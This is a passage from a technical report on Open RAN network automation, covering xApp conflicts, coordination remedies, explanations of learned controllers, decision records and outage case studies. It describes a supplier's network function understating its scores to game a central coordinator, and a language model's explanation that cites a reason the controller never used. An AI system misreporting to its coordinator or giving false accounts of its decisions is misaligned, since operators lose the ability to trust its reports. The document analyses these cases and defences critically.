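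These xApps were simpler than real controllers. Each drew a new allocation at random every quarter of a second, around its own average, so it could not react to the other. Learned controllers might adapt to each other or might compete harder, and this experiment cannot show which. Whether a change does harm also depends on the service. Broadband users lost 16.4% under the same change that gave low-latency traffic 51% more capacity and shortened its queue by 84%.

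Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, tested xApp conflicts on real radio equipment with five ordinary phones. One xApp divided the cell among three slices about every four seconds, and three others each guaranteed 40% of the cell to one user in a slice. In 17 minutes, a detector logged 147 cases in which a user's guarantee exceeded its whole slice's share, and 49 in which the guarantees totalled more than the whole cell.

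The counts are weak evidence of how common conflicts are, because the settings made conflicts inevitable. No slice could receive more than 39%, and three guarantees of 40% add up to 120%. The detector also logged 11 "implicit" conflicts, but Sinha and colleagues caution that changing traffic could have caused these without any interaction between xApps. They did not resolve any of the conflicts or measure their effect on users.

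Their findings about enforcement are more useful. By a throughput-based estimate, slices exceeded their maximum share in 13% of readings in one period and 39% in a busier one, so the base station was not strictly enforcing the maximum. It also rejected 11 of the 207 per-user commands because phones had reconnected under new identifiers. Software that checked only the commands would have wrongly concluded that the limits held and that all the guarantees had taken effect.

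The best figures on the gain from mitigation come from Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*. They simulated 13 base stations and 117 users, with a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp making opposing requests for transmit power in half-second cycles. The operator's limit on signal strength was −95 dBm, where less negative values mean a stronger signal.

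| Approach | Throughput (Mbps) | Energy (joules) | Decisions with the signal below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always takes priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

The plain priority rule raised throughput by 12%, and triage added about 4% to that. Triage predicts the signal that the two requests would produce together, with a margin of ±3.36 dB based on the predictor's past errors. If even the low end of that range meets the limit, both requests go through. If even the high end misses it, the software cuts back the energy saver's request. If the limit falls within the range, the software withholds the energy saver's request for up to two cycles and checks again. Suppose the signal is still at −92.5 dBm after two cycles and the requests are for 1 dB up and 1 dB down. The software then allows 14%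 of the power cut, the most that keeps the low end of the range at the limit.

Wadud and colleagues report 30% fewer interventions than with fixed priority. In the run behind that figure, triage cut back the energy saver in 280 of 400 conflicts and withheld the request in another 101. Only 19 conflicts went through untouched, so the reduction is 4.75% if every altered decision counts. The paper's statistical guarantee is also narrow, because it caps only how often the software wrongly lets both requests through. The software rarely let both through at all, and the signal was still below the limit at 58.2% of decisions. Oddly, blocking power cuts reduced energy use. The paper offers no physical explanation, though stronger signals may have let the base stations send the same data in less time.

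### Comparing the remedies

Remedies differ in what they must know about the controllers and in how long they take. Speed matters a great deal to an xApp because, as Belter and Głąbowski point out, the time to reach a decision, check it and carry it out must fit within the loop. In a hypothetical 10-millisecond loop that takes 6 milliseconds to decide and 3 to send the command, 1 millisecond is left for the check.

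| Remedy | What it needs to know | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Which applications share a setting, and which one ranks higher | One comparison, so it fits a 10-millisecond loop |
| Coordinator that approves changes | Every pending change and its likely effect on the protected KPIs | One prediction per conflict, plus up to 1 second if it waits, as in triage |
| Joint optimisation | How good each possible setting would be for each goal | A search through the settings in every cycle |
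| Negotiation | Little in advance, but the applications must be able to make counter-offers | Several rounds of messages |
| Rollback after harm | The earlier settings, and which change did the harm | No delay beforehand, but users have worse service until measurements reveal the problem |

Fixed priority is the natural choice for the fastest loops, but it applies the same ranking whatever a request would do. In the 400 conflicts that Wadud and colleagues counted, the energy-saving application lost every time, even when its request would have done no harm. Ranking the commands for one setting also doesn't stop two applications from interfering with each other through different settings.

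A coordinator can save time by doing part of its work before deployment. PACIFISTA runs each application separately in a test environment and records how its KPIs are distributed. It then scores each pair from 0 to 1 by how far their distributions differ, and the operator sets the highest acceptable score. With a limit of 0.25, one of the tested xApps could run only with the partner that reduced throughput by 16.4%. A limit of 0.5 would admit two more partners but still exclude the worst, which scored 0.59 and reduced throughput by 31.8%. The scoring adds no time to the control loop at run time. However, a pair that is compatible at low load may conflict at high load, so the operator needs scores for each condition it expects. The scores also only help decide which applications to install, and do not resolve individual conflicts between two that passed.

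Joint optimisation searches for one setting that serves both goals. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation of seven cells. The software considers the power levels requested by the energy saver and the throughput xApp, plus 19 levels in between. A digital twin predicts the throughput at each of these 21 levels, and the software subtracts an energy penalty and picks the level with the highest score. It also compares each prediction with the result. When the average error grows too large, it stops using the twin and returns to the level that has scored best on the live network so far.

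When the twin was wrong about the power of neighbouring cells by 10 dB, this fallback reduced the average shortfall against the best possible score from 11.19 to 0.55. But the "live network" was the same simulator with that one number changed, and the twin was accurate for the first ten steps, while the software was learning which settings worked. The fallback setting also never expires, so it could date from conditions that no longer hold. Almohammedi and colleagues acknowledge that a fast-changing network would need some way to age it.

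Time is the other difficulty. Each prediction in the experiment covered half a second of network operation. The twin would have to run about 1,000 times faster than real time to simulate 21 of them one after another within a 10-millisecond loop, and more than ten times faster even for a 1-second loop. A fast xApp would therefore need precomputed results or a much simpler model.

Joint optimisation is harder to trust when the suppliers' own software scores each setting. *Coordination, Trust and Orchestration of Cognitive, Open, Multi-Vendor Network Automation Functions* (Banerjee, 2023), a thesis written largely at Nokia, uses a central coordinator that maximises the product of the applications' scores, known as the Nash social welfare function. This favours compromises, because one very low score greatly lowers the whole product. In this illustration, the coordinator would choose medium power.

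| Power | Energy saver's score | Coverage application's true score | Product | Product if the coverage application reports 0.1 for medium power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The coverage application gets high power, and a true score of 0.95 instead of 0.6, by understating how well medium power suits it. A supplier has a commercial reason to build a function that misreports like this, since its product would then appear to outperform its rivals. Banerjee shows in simulation that a manipulative function can learn the coordinator's behaviour and make the network as a whole perform worse. He proposes a statistical detector and, where the operator cannot shut the function down, adding random noise to the coordinator's decisions. Suppliers have less opportunity to misreport when the coordinator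 measures KPIs itself, as in the triage and digital twin experiments.

Negotiation lets the applications keep their internal workings private, but each round takes time. If a round took 20 milliseconds, five rounds would use a tenth of a 1-second loop and would not fit in a 10-millisecond one. Belter and Głąbowski therefore recommend negotiation mainly for slower loops, such as those run by rApps. When time runs out, their design rejects the lower-priority change and lets the other proceed.

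Rollback needs the least knowledge in advance, which makes it useful against implicit conflicts that nobody foresaw. Its weakness is attribution. If two loops changed the same cell within a second and calls began to drop, the measurements may not show which change to undo. Some actions also have no simple reverse. Undoing the move of a running service, for instance, takes another move, with its own interruption. (A later section describes cloud automation that undid its own work.)

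### Storing the assumptions behind a decision

Apart from rollback, these remedies mostly check a change when an application proposes it. A change that is harmless then can become harmful ten minutes later because another loop has altered the conditions. The Simplex arrangement from the previous section does not solve this either, because it guards against one untrustworthy controller, and here both controllers may be trustworthy.

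In September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski proposed a way to deal with such changes. Their system stores each decision as an action, the assumptions that must hold for the action to be acceptable, and the resources, rules and other loops that it depends on. A separate layer between the controllers and the network re-checks the decision when one of these changes, so approval lasts only while the assumptions hold.

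The layer can accept, modify, delay, reject or roll back an action. The choice depends first on priority, which is based on how critical the service is, the order of priorities in the operator's policies and how urgent the action is. It also depends on how much damage the conflict could do and how easily the network can reverse the action. For fast loops, the layer makes only simple comparisons before an action and does deeper analysis in the background for later cycles.

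The stored dependencies also reduce the number of checks. Ten loops form 45 pairs and 50 loops form 1,225, so comparing every pair soon becomes slow. The layer can instead check only the loops that share a dependency with the new action. These loops do not necessarily conflict, because many loops use the same cell without trouble.

### An energy loop and a traffic loop

Belter and Głąbowski illustrate the idea with an energy loop that tries to switch off a carrier, a block of radio spectrum on which a cell transmits. They give no load figures, so the ones here are illustrative. A cell has two equal carriers, and load is measured against their combined capacity, so one carrier can handle a load of 50%. The energy loop may switch off the second carrier if load stays below 40%. The neighbouring cell is crowded, and the traffic loop has no record of the switched-off carrier.

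| Minute | Energy loop | Traffic loop | Load | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures 35% and switches off the second carrier | No action | 35% | 50% |
| 1 | No action | Moves users in from the neighbour | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | Measures 65% and switches the carrier on | Detects slow downloads and moves the users back | 35% | 100% |
| 3 | Measures 35% and switches off the second carrier | No action | 35% | 50% |

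At minute 2, both loops correct the same overload. Their combined correction restores the conditions that led to it, so the cycle repeats every three minutes. If only the energy loop had reacted, the cell would have settled at 65% load with both carriers on. Whether the network oscillates can therefore depend on small differences in timing, and a short test could easily miss the oscillation.

Separate thresholds for switching off and on, like those that stop a Simplex system from flipping back and forth, would not help here unless the "on" threshold were above 65%. The cell would then stay overloaded.

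The proposed layer stores the energy loop's decision from minute 0 with the assumption "load below 40%". At minute 1, the traffic loop proposes to move users in, and the layer estimates that this would raise load to 65%. That would break the stored assumption, and the operator's policies put service ahead of energy saving. The layer therefore switches the carrier back on, confirms that it is working and only then lets the users move. Because the cell now has a load of 65% and its full capacity, the energy loop does not switch anything off, the traffic loop has no overload to correct, and the oscillation does not start.

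In Belter and Głąbowski's version, the layer receives a forecast of higher demand before the carrier is off, so it reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which keeps part of the energy saving. In both versions, the layer has to check assumptions against proposed changes as well as measurements. If it waited for a measured load of 65%, users would already have slow downloads, and the traffic loop might already be moving them back.

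### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The example works because the energy loop's assumption is a single number that an engineer chose. A neural network trained to save energy contains no such statement, and its reasons are hard to extract. Belter and Głąbowski suggest building the list from four other sources:

- limits that the operator sets, such as a maximum load for any carrier shutdown
- the conditions at the moment of the decision
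- explanation methods that estimate which inputs mattered
- a record of when similar decisions turned out well or badly

Operator limits are the most dependable of these, but they cover only what somebody anticipated. Recording the conditions works with any model, and the proposal uses it as a fallback when little else is known. The decision is then treated as valid only while the relevant conditions stay as they were. This could make the layer re-check decisions very often. If a decision record held 20 measurements, and each had an independent 5% chance of leaving its permitted range in a given cycle, at least one would do so in 64% of cycles. With wider ranges, the layer would re-check less often but detect fewer real problems.

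A missing assumption is more dangerous, because the check passes when it should not. Suppose the model switches off carriers on Thursday evenings because Thursdays were quiet throughout its training data. This is safe only if there is no concert at the nearby arena, but neither the operator's limits nor the cell's measurements cover concerts. The layer would detect no problem until the crowd arrived.

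Belter and Głąbowski have not tested the proposal. They list as open questions its delay, how it behaves with many loops and whether the assumptions are complete. The nearest experimental support comes from a simulation by Almohammedi and colleagues, in which software in effect re-checks one assumption, that the digital twin is accurate. An operator could start small by recording one or two numerical assumptions for each carrier shutdown and counting how often another loop makes them false.

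## Explaining decisions and proving what was done

The assumptions stored with a decision help software decide whether to keep it, but people need other information, depending on their job. An engineer handling a fault must find out within minutes which change caused it and whether undoing that change is safe. A manager deciding whether to let a controller run on 1,000 more cells needs to know how it usually behaves and when it goes wrong. An auditor or regulator may ask a year later which version of the software acted, who had permitted it, and how to verify the answers.

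### Six accounts of one decision

Suppose the system switches off cell 7, in an office district, at one in the morning to save energy. A learned controller proposes the change from three inputs: the load on cell 7, the load on neighbouring cell 8, and the hour. A policy allows the change only if cell 7's load is below 10% and the coverage map shows that cell 8 covers the same streets. Forty minutes later, staff at a night clinic report having no signal. A technician had tilted cell 8's antenna a week earlier, and nobody had updated the map.

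| Mechanism | Its account of the switch-off |
|---|---|
| Reasoning engine's trace | Load of 3% is below 10%; coverage map, last updated 42 days ago, lists cell 8 as cover; proposal approved |
| Intent report | Energy target met; district coverage target met |
| Input scores | Low load added 0.40 to the score for switching off; the late hour added 0.20 |
| Contrastive explanation | Off rather than low power, because off should save more energy with no more failed calls |
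| Symbolic summary | When load is low and the hour is late, the controller switches the cell off |
| Language model's account | "Traffic was low and cell 8 provided good coverage, so it was safe to switch cell 7 off" |

The engineer can find the outdated map only through the trace. The language model's account is the easiest to read but the most misleading, because it cites coverage, which is not one of the controller's inputs.

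### Traces and intent reports

The reasoning engine produces a trace by logging each fact it retrieves and each rule it applies. The trace shows the actual cause of the approval, since the engine used those facts and rules to reach it. The facts may still be wrong, but the engineer can check the map's age. For the learned controller, the trace can record that it proposed the switch-off, but not why.

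Ericsson wants a cognitive network to explain both its actions and how it reached its current state. Explaining the state is harder. If a traffic loop had also moved users to cell 8 and a coverage loop had changed the cell's power, the clinic's problem could have resulted from three decisions. The engineer would have to put three traces in the right order, which requires synchronised clocks and shared names for the cells.

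An intent report gives the status described earlier, which software determines by comparing measurements with the targets. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* describes adding explanations to these reports, such as why the system rejected an intent, cannot meet a requirement or had to take an action. The explanations would go from the radio network up to the service and business layers. Without them, the report on cell 7 is accurate but useless to the engineer, because the district's average coverage doesn't show that a few streets have no signal.

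### Scores for the inputs

A common way to score inputs uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Software replaces the inputs with typical values, then restores the real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the controller's output.

Suppose the controller's score for switching off is 0.30 with a typical load and hour. Substituting the real load alone raises it to 0.60, the real hour alone to 0.40, and both to 0.90. Load therefore adds 0.30 if substituted first and 0.50 if second, an average of 0.40. The hour adds 0.10 if first and 0.30 if second, an average of 0.20. The two averages add up to the full rise of 0.60.

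These scores describe how the controller's output depends on its inputs, but they also depend on which input values count as typical. The late hour gets some of the credit if engineers take typical values from the whole day, but almost none if they take them from other nights. The method also feeds the controller combinations of inputs that rarely occur, such as a busy office district at one in the morning, and its output for these may mean little.

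The number of combinations doubles with every input and reaches about a million with 20, so practical tools work from a sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* points out that an explanation method has to suit the timescale of its control loop, so speed matters. The survey describes AE-MAPPO, a method that needs less computation because it uses attention weights, which the controller already calculates to set how strongly it draws on each input. But an input can have a large weight and no effect on the action, so an engineer should change the input and rerun the controller before trusting the explanation.

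Input scores are probably most useful to developers before release. A high score for an input that should be irrelevant, such as a cell's identification number, suggests that training went wrong.

### Why this action and not another

A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with an alternative. Ericsson's BEERL method does this for antenna tilt, for example by explaining why a controller tilted an antenna up instead of down. Temporal Policy Decomposition, another Ericsson method, adds the outcomes the controller expects later, which helps when the controller accepts a worse result now for a better one later.

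For cell 7, the contrast shows that the controller predicted no extra failed calls. The engineer can see from this that the prediction was wrong, but not that the map was the reason. The contrast reflects the cause of the decision only if the controller compares such estimates when it chooses an action. Many learned controllers output an action directly, so the estimates must come from a separate model, which may not match the controller.

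A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have altered the decision. An example is that the controller would have left cell 7 on if the load had been 8%. The engineer can confirm this by rerunning the controller with that load. However, the explanation describes only the controller's behavior. On the actual network, the clinic would still have had no signal from cell 8 at that load.

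### Summaries of a learned controller

A manager cares more about how the controller usually behaves than about what it did on one night. *EXPLORA* (2023), an early explanation method for Open RAN, builds a graph that links a controller's actions to features of the network's state. Its experiments covered several learned controllers for network slicing and scheduling. The software also used the explanations to find and replace actions that would probably earn little reward, which could improve overall performance.

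This is evidence that the graph contains useful information about the effects of actions, but not that engineers understood the controller better. Once explanations start to change actions, the explaining software becomes part of the control loop, so the operator has to test it and log the action replacements it makes.

*SymbXRL* (2026) produces statements closer to ordinary rules. It translates numerical states and actions into first-order logic, a formal language for describing things and their relations, and arranges the results in a knowledge graph. Engineers can steer the controller by writing high-level rules in the same terms. *SymbXRL* presents its explanations as more intuitive than those of earlier work, but the translation loses detail. If "low load" covers everything below 10%, the summary cannot show any difference in how the controller treats 3% and 9%.

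A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, is another kind of summary. *inRAN* (2026) reports that the METIS method uses such trees to interpret learned controllers with almost no loss of performance, but that methods like this are poorly suited to models that keep changing. After retraining, the old tree may describe behaviour that the controller no longer has.

Suppliers may quote the share of decisions in which the summary matches the controller, but that figure can be high even when the summary is worthless. If a controller leaves cells on in 95% of its decisions, the summary "always leave the cell on" matches it 95% of the time and explains none of the switch-offs. A buyer should ask for the match rate on switch-offs alone, and especially on those that caused trouble.

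Lu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by replacing the original controller with readable formulas, though this lowers the reward, as described earlier. The formulas use concepts that a model has learned to derive from raw measurements, so a label such as "congested" could still cover situations that an engineer would describe differently.

Ericsson has also researched Autonomous Policy Explanations (APE), which answers questions about how a learned controller behaves. ("Policy" here means the controller's learned behaviour, not a written rule.) In one example, the user asks when the controller tilts an antenna up, and APE answers that it does so when the cell has good signal quality and high throughput. In another, the user asks what the controller does when coverage is low, and APE answers that it tilts the antenna up. A manager who asked only the first question would not have learned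 about the low-coverage case.

### Accounts written by a language model

Ericsson has used a language model to turn the input scores of a tilt controller into sentences, and describes the result as more flexible than APE. Because the scores are still available, a conventional program can check that every reason in the text was an input to the controller. This check would have caught the false claim about cell 8's coverage.

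A language model's account of its own decision has no such backing. Ericsson warns that a model's step-by-step explanations have the same reliability problems as the rest of its output. They can be fluent and plausible but leave out what determined the action.

*X-RIC* (2026) combines a learned controller with reasoning modules that write a rationale for each decision. In a network-slicing case study, it reports 89% lower operating costs than the baselines while meeting the time limits of Open RAN's near-real-time platform. The cost reduction measures how good the actions were but doesn't show whether the rationales were true.

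Engineers can test a rationale by changing the fact it names. If low load is the stated reason for switching a cell off, but the system still switches it off at 60% load, the rationale is false or at least incomplete. Ericsson suggests measuring how much a model's output changes when the prompt changes slightly. This reveals unstable explanations, but not wrong explanations that the model repeats consistently.

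### Do explanations improve decisions?

In the energy-saving case Ericsson describes, engineers used Shapley-based scores to check a learned controller before deployment and APE to check its behaviour afterwards. The company reports that this established the customer's trust in moving the controller from the simulator to a live network. It reports no comparison with engineers who did not have the explanations, so the case cannot show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

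The same is true of an older pilot with ENCQOR, a 5G programme funded by the Canadian government. Ericsson's *To deliver cognitive networks, we build human trust in AI* reports that "AI and explainability techniques" reduced the procedures needed to operate network slices by up to 35%. The figure covers both together, so the explanations may have contributed much of the reduction or none of it.

An operator could run its own test. Suppose engineers review 100 past proposals, of which 90 were sound and 10 harmful (illustrative figures).

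| | Sound proposals accepted | Harmful proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 2 | 80 |
| With explanations | 86 | 5 | 91 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 80 to 91, but the engineers also let through more than twice as many harmful changes. That might be acceptable for energy saving, but not for changes that can cut off emergency calls. A test that measures only accuracy, or only how much engineers trust the system, would not show that more harmful changes get through.

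### The record behind a decision

An explanation is a claim about why something happened, and other people need evidence to check it. In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, argues that logs may not be enough. Operators must be able to reconstruct a decision, including where the model came from, what instructions it had and whether it stayed within its permissions.

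For cell 7, a sufficient record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Content for cell 7 (illustrative) | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Both loads, the hour and the coverage map, with the age of each | Whether the inputs were correct and recent |
| Versions | Controller 4.2, switch-off policy 11 | Whether the same software gives the same answer again |
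| Alternatives rejected | Low power, scored 0.70; leave on, scored 0.10 | Whether a safer option was available |
| Permission | Standing approval for night switch-offs in this district, with the approver's name and an expiry date | Whether the system had the authority to act |
| Action | Old and new settings, and the base station's confirmation | Whether the change really took place |
| Outcome | Failed calls and load on cell 8 over the next hour, and any rollback | Whether the change did harm |

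The confirmation matters because base stations sometimes reject commands, as Sinha and colleagues found.

With the inputs and the version, an investigator can rerun the controller and see whether it makes the same choice. If the controller sometimes explores at random, the record must also include the random numbers it used. A language model can produce different text from the same input, so the operator has to store the original output. Ericsson also recommends keeping training data where possible, so investigators can check it for faults after an incident.

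Storing decision records is easy for slow loops but difficult for fast ones. Suppose each record takes 2 kilobytes and the network has 10,000 cells. A loop that makes one decision per cell every 15 minutes generates about 1.9 gigabytes a day, while one that decides every 10 milliseconds generates about 173 terabytes a day. For fast loops, the system could keep a few minutes of full records and store them permanently only when a safety shield intervenes or a KPI falls below its limit. It should also save a random sample, because harm that triggers neither condition would otherwise go unrecorded.

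The system that makes the changes should not be able to edit the records. Separate sources, such as customers' complaints or the base stations' own counters, provide a further check on the outcome.

### Tools from several vendors

Complete records are harder to keep when a decision depends on another company's software. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, give an example in which one vendor's agent relies on another vendor's tool to recommend antenna tilts and transmit power. After a faulty update, the recommendations drift outside the approved range. The tool's vendor notices and limits it to low-risk work, but has no standard way to tell the other vendor, whose agent keeps using the tool without restriction.

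The three Ericsson employees propose adding an entry for each tool to 3GPP's standard model of network resources. Any authorised management system could then look up how far to trust the tool and receive a notice when that level of trust changed. Each vendor would implement the common standard once, whereas five vendors exchanging this information through pairwise agreements would need ten of them.

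Every tool starts with a score of 100, which then changes according to the formula

trust score = 100 − sum of (weight × penalty)

and cannot fall below zero. The penalties, each from 0 to 100, cover drift from approved settings, access to equipment outside the tool's scope, damage to KPIs, inconsistent advice and other anomalies. In the paper's example, a drift penalty of 60 with a weight of 0.3 costs 18 points, a KPI penalty of 40 with a weight of 0.25 costs 10, and an anomaly costs 3. The score falls to 69, just below the threshold of 70 for closer monitoring.

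| State | What the tool may do | When it can drop to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Read and change settings | At once |
| Monitored | Read and change settings, under closer monitoring | After 24 hours by default |
| Restricted | Only read | After another 4 hours |
| Revoked | Nothing | When the operator confirms its removal |

The waiting periods prevent a brief dip in a KPI from disabling a good tool. They also let a previously trusted tool that has been compromised keep changing the network for a day after the first alarm, unless the operator intervenes or the other vendors stop using it. Sharma and colleagues report that, in simulations, standard notices cut containment time from hours to near real time. To achieve this in practice, recipients would have to act on a notice while the tool's official state still allowed it to make changes.

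The formulas need correcting too. The KPI penalty depends on the size of a change, not its direction, so a tool that raises download speed by 40% loses as many points as one that lowers it by 40%. Another rule counts only the larger of two penalties if both result from the same action on the same equipment within 60 seconds. If the drift and the KPI damage in the example met that condition, the score would be 79 and the tool would remain fully trusted. Sharma and colleagues describe their formulas and thresholds as illustrative, so a standard could fix both problems while keeping the basic design.

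Vendors' incentives may be a bigger obstacle, because in the proposal each vendor's management system keeps the scores for its own tools, and a vendor has little commercial reason to publicise a fault. An operator would do better to calculate at least the KPI penalty from its own measurements.

The most useful feature for investigators is a search of past actions, which traces the settings and services that a tool influenced during a chosen period once it is no longer trusted. If cell 7's outdated map came from a faulty mapping tool, the operator could look for other cells that the system had switched off because of that tool. The proposed action log records the tool, the equipment, the time, the outcome and the settings before and after. It has no fields for the measurements behind the action, the rejected alternatives or the approval, so an operator would have to add these to reconstruct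 a decision.

### What the 72% and 14% mean

Few operators seem able to produce good evidence at present. *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* (Newman) reports a survey of AI decision-makers in 130 operators by TM Forum and the IBM Institute for Business Value. In the survey, 72% of respondents were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only about one in five of these, or 14% of all the operators, could produce "externally reviewable evidence" of it.

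The press release from TM Forum (2026) shortens this to operators that "can produce evidence to prove it", and much of the news coverage uses the shorter wording. The original sets a higher standard, because an operator with thorough internal tests that no outsider could review would meet the press release's wording but not Newman's. The operators also reported these answers themselves, and nobody appears to have inspected the evidence of the 14%. With a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

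The gap between the two figures is still too wide to dismiss. Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, distinguishes governance, which sets rules and ways to monitor them, from assurance, which requires evidence that people and systems follow those rules. The survey found that governance was roughly keeping pace with deployment, contrary to its designers' expectations, but that assurance lagged behind. Newman concludes that autonomous systems need to generate evidence continuously while they run, because occasional statements from auditors will not be enough. The case of cell 7 fits this conclusion, since an annual review would have found nothing wrong with the switch-off policy.

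### The planned certification

TM Forum has a commercial interest in this problem because it is developing certificates to address it. In October 2026 it announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with Accenture. ServiceNow, Amazon Web Services and ten founding operators support the certification, according to TelecomTV. Lupo justifies it partly by the limits of the autonomy levels: "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." An operator can hold a Level 4 certificate even if it cannot reconstruct any of its decisions.

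The certification is not yet available. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes a multi-year collaboration to develop it, and TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no date. The certification will examine how mature an operator's governance is, how ready its staff are and how it handles operational accountability. TelecomTV's *What’s up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* adds that operators will be able to compare themselves with others, have their trust levels validated and train their staff.

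On this description, the certification mainly assesses organisations, not the behaviour of their controllers. It might go beyond paperwork, because TM Forum expects operators to show that their controls exist and how well they work, but much depends on what the certification accepts as proof. For the rule that protected cell 7's users, an assessor could read the policy, inspect a sample of past decisions, or give the system an outdated map and see whether it still switches the cell off. Only the outdated map would test how the system behaves when its data is wrong.

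A TM Forum hackathon in Dallas came closer to such a test. More than 200 developers in 40 teams built controls for a simulated autonomous network. The winning team demonstrated software that stopped operations that exceeded set limits and asked a person for approval. A simulated network is a much easier setting than a live one, and the hackathon was separate from the certification.

Operators should also want an assessor that does not sell advice on the certificate. Accenture's head of responsible AI sits on the board of the TM Forum programme responsible for this area, so the consultancy could advise operators on a certificate it helped design. TM Forum is defining a separate certification with Mauritius Telecom for running AI models as a service, which will cover monitoring, security and cost, among other subjects (TM Forum, 2026).

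Operators can test a supplier without waiting for either certificate. They can pick a past decision at random, preferably from those that went badly, and ask the supplier to reconstruct it from the records while an engineer who was not involved checks each step.

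## What has gone wrong when automated decisions had no effective review

The most detailed public accounts of bad network decisions involve conventional automation and human error, not learned controllers. No operator or regulator appears to have officially blamed an AI-driven function for an outage in 2025 or 2026, though weak incident reporting may partly explain this. The conventional cases are still relevant to cognitive networks, because their controllers would rely on the same kinds of approvals, protective shutdowns and management connections that failed in those cases.

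### An unproven claim about AI

On 14 January 2026, Verizon's mobile network in the United States failed for at least ten hours. ABC Money's *Inside The Verizon Outage That Was Caused By A Single Line* (2026) blames "a single line of AI-generated code" and claims that Verizon acknowledged this, but it cites no document or named witness. Verizon's statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'* (2026), mentions only a software issue under review. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave no cause when it asked the public for evidence in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). A "software issue" could include AI-written code, so the claim could be true, but it is still a rumour.

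Other recent outages have ordinary explanations. In September 2025 the Australian operator Optus began an upgrade without diverting calls to another part of its network, and 605 people could not reach the emergency number over about 15 hours. Its chief executive called this "human error", according to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*. Its rival Telstra had a nationwide outage in 2026 because of a software fault in a server that sets the network's time. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* reports that Telstra had ignored a supplier's warning about that server.

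### How a high-risk change at Rogers became low-risk

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, internet and home telephone services across the country. The outage cut off more than 12 million customers, as well as businesses that depended on Rogers, including the payment system Interac. The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator. The review relies mainly on Rogers' own answers, and the public version omits many technical details.

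Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network. Distribution routers connected its core routers to the networks that reach customers. The distribution routers had access to more routes (records of how to reach other parts of the internet) than the core routers could handle, so a filter limited which ones they passed on.

Rogers was upgrading this core network in seven phases. It rated the first change as high risk and later ones as medium. Because earlier changes had succeeded, its risk algorithm had reduced the rating to low by the sixth phase. Staff therefore did not need to examine the change more closely, get higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory.

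At 4:43 in the morning, staff deleted the filter from a distribution router while tidying its configuration. The router began passing a full set of internet routes to the core, where equipment started to fail within two minutes. By 4:58 the core routers had received more routes than their memory could hold and could no longer handle traffic. These routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept. According to Xona Partners, such a limit would have prevented the outage.

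The earlier phases had succeeded, but they involved different changes, so their success showed little about what would happen without the filter. Xona Partners calls the low risk rating an oversight because it ignored the danger of changing how routes pass into the core, which the industry normally treats as high-risk work.

In the rating, evidence about likelihood also obscured the size of the possible damage. Suppose five successful phases had justified lowering the estimated chance of a nationwide failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 (both figures are illustrative). With 12 million customers at risk, the expected harm would still equal cutting off 12,000 people for the whole outage. A laboratory test would cost little by comparison. An operator should rate likelihood and damage separately, and use past successes to lower only the likelihood, and only for similar changes.

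### Why the engineers could not reach the equipment

Rogers' engineers managed their routers through a network that ran over the same core. When the core failed, they lost remote access to the equipment they needed to repair. The network operations centre had no backup connection from another company, and most staff used Rogers for their own phones and internet.

The first staff reached Rogers' operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the outage began. Almost five hours passed before Rogers sent SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Technicians also had to travel to the routers. Without the error logs, they took about 14 hours to find the cause.

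Rogers had made more than one change that night, and the incident team identified two as possible causes. Technicians first concentrated on the core routers, where the failure was visible, instead of the distribution routers that were flooding them. The earlier section on running several loops described this problem of knowing which change to undo. Rogers faced it with only a handful of changes, all made by people.

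The routers also lacked automatic rollback for changes that an engineer does not confirm. Xona Partners is unsure whether rollback would have helped on the distribution routers. Timing might have been a problem, because core equipment took up to two minutes to start failing. An engineer who confirmed the change after one minute would have cancelled the rollback before anything went wrong. The rollback delay has to be longer than the time a fault takes to appear. Even if the filter had been restored, the core routers might not have restarted.

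### A protective shutdown at AT&T

AT&T's outage on 22 February 2024 began after an employee added a new network element at 2:42 in the morning to expand capacity. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), one employee had configured the element wrongly and another had loaded the change. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the change, but nobody did, and nothing stopped the second employee from loading it. AT&T's laboratory tests had also missed the error.

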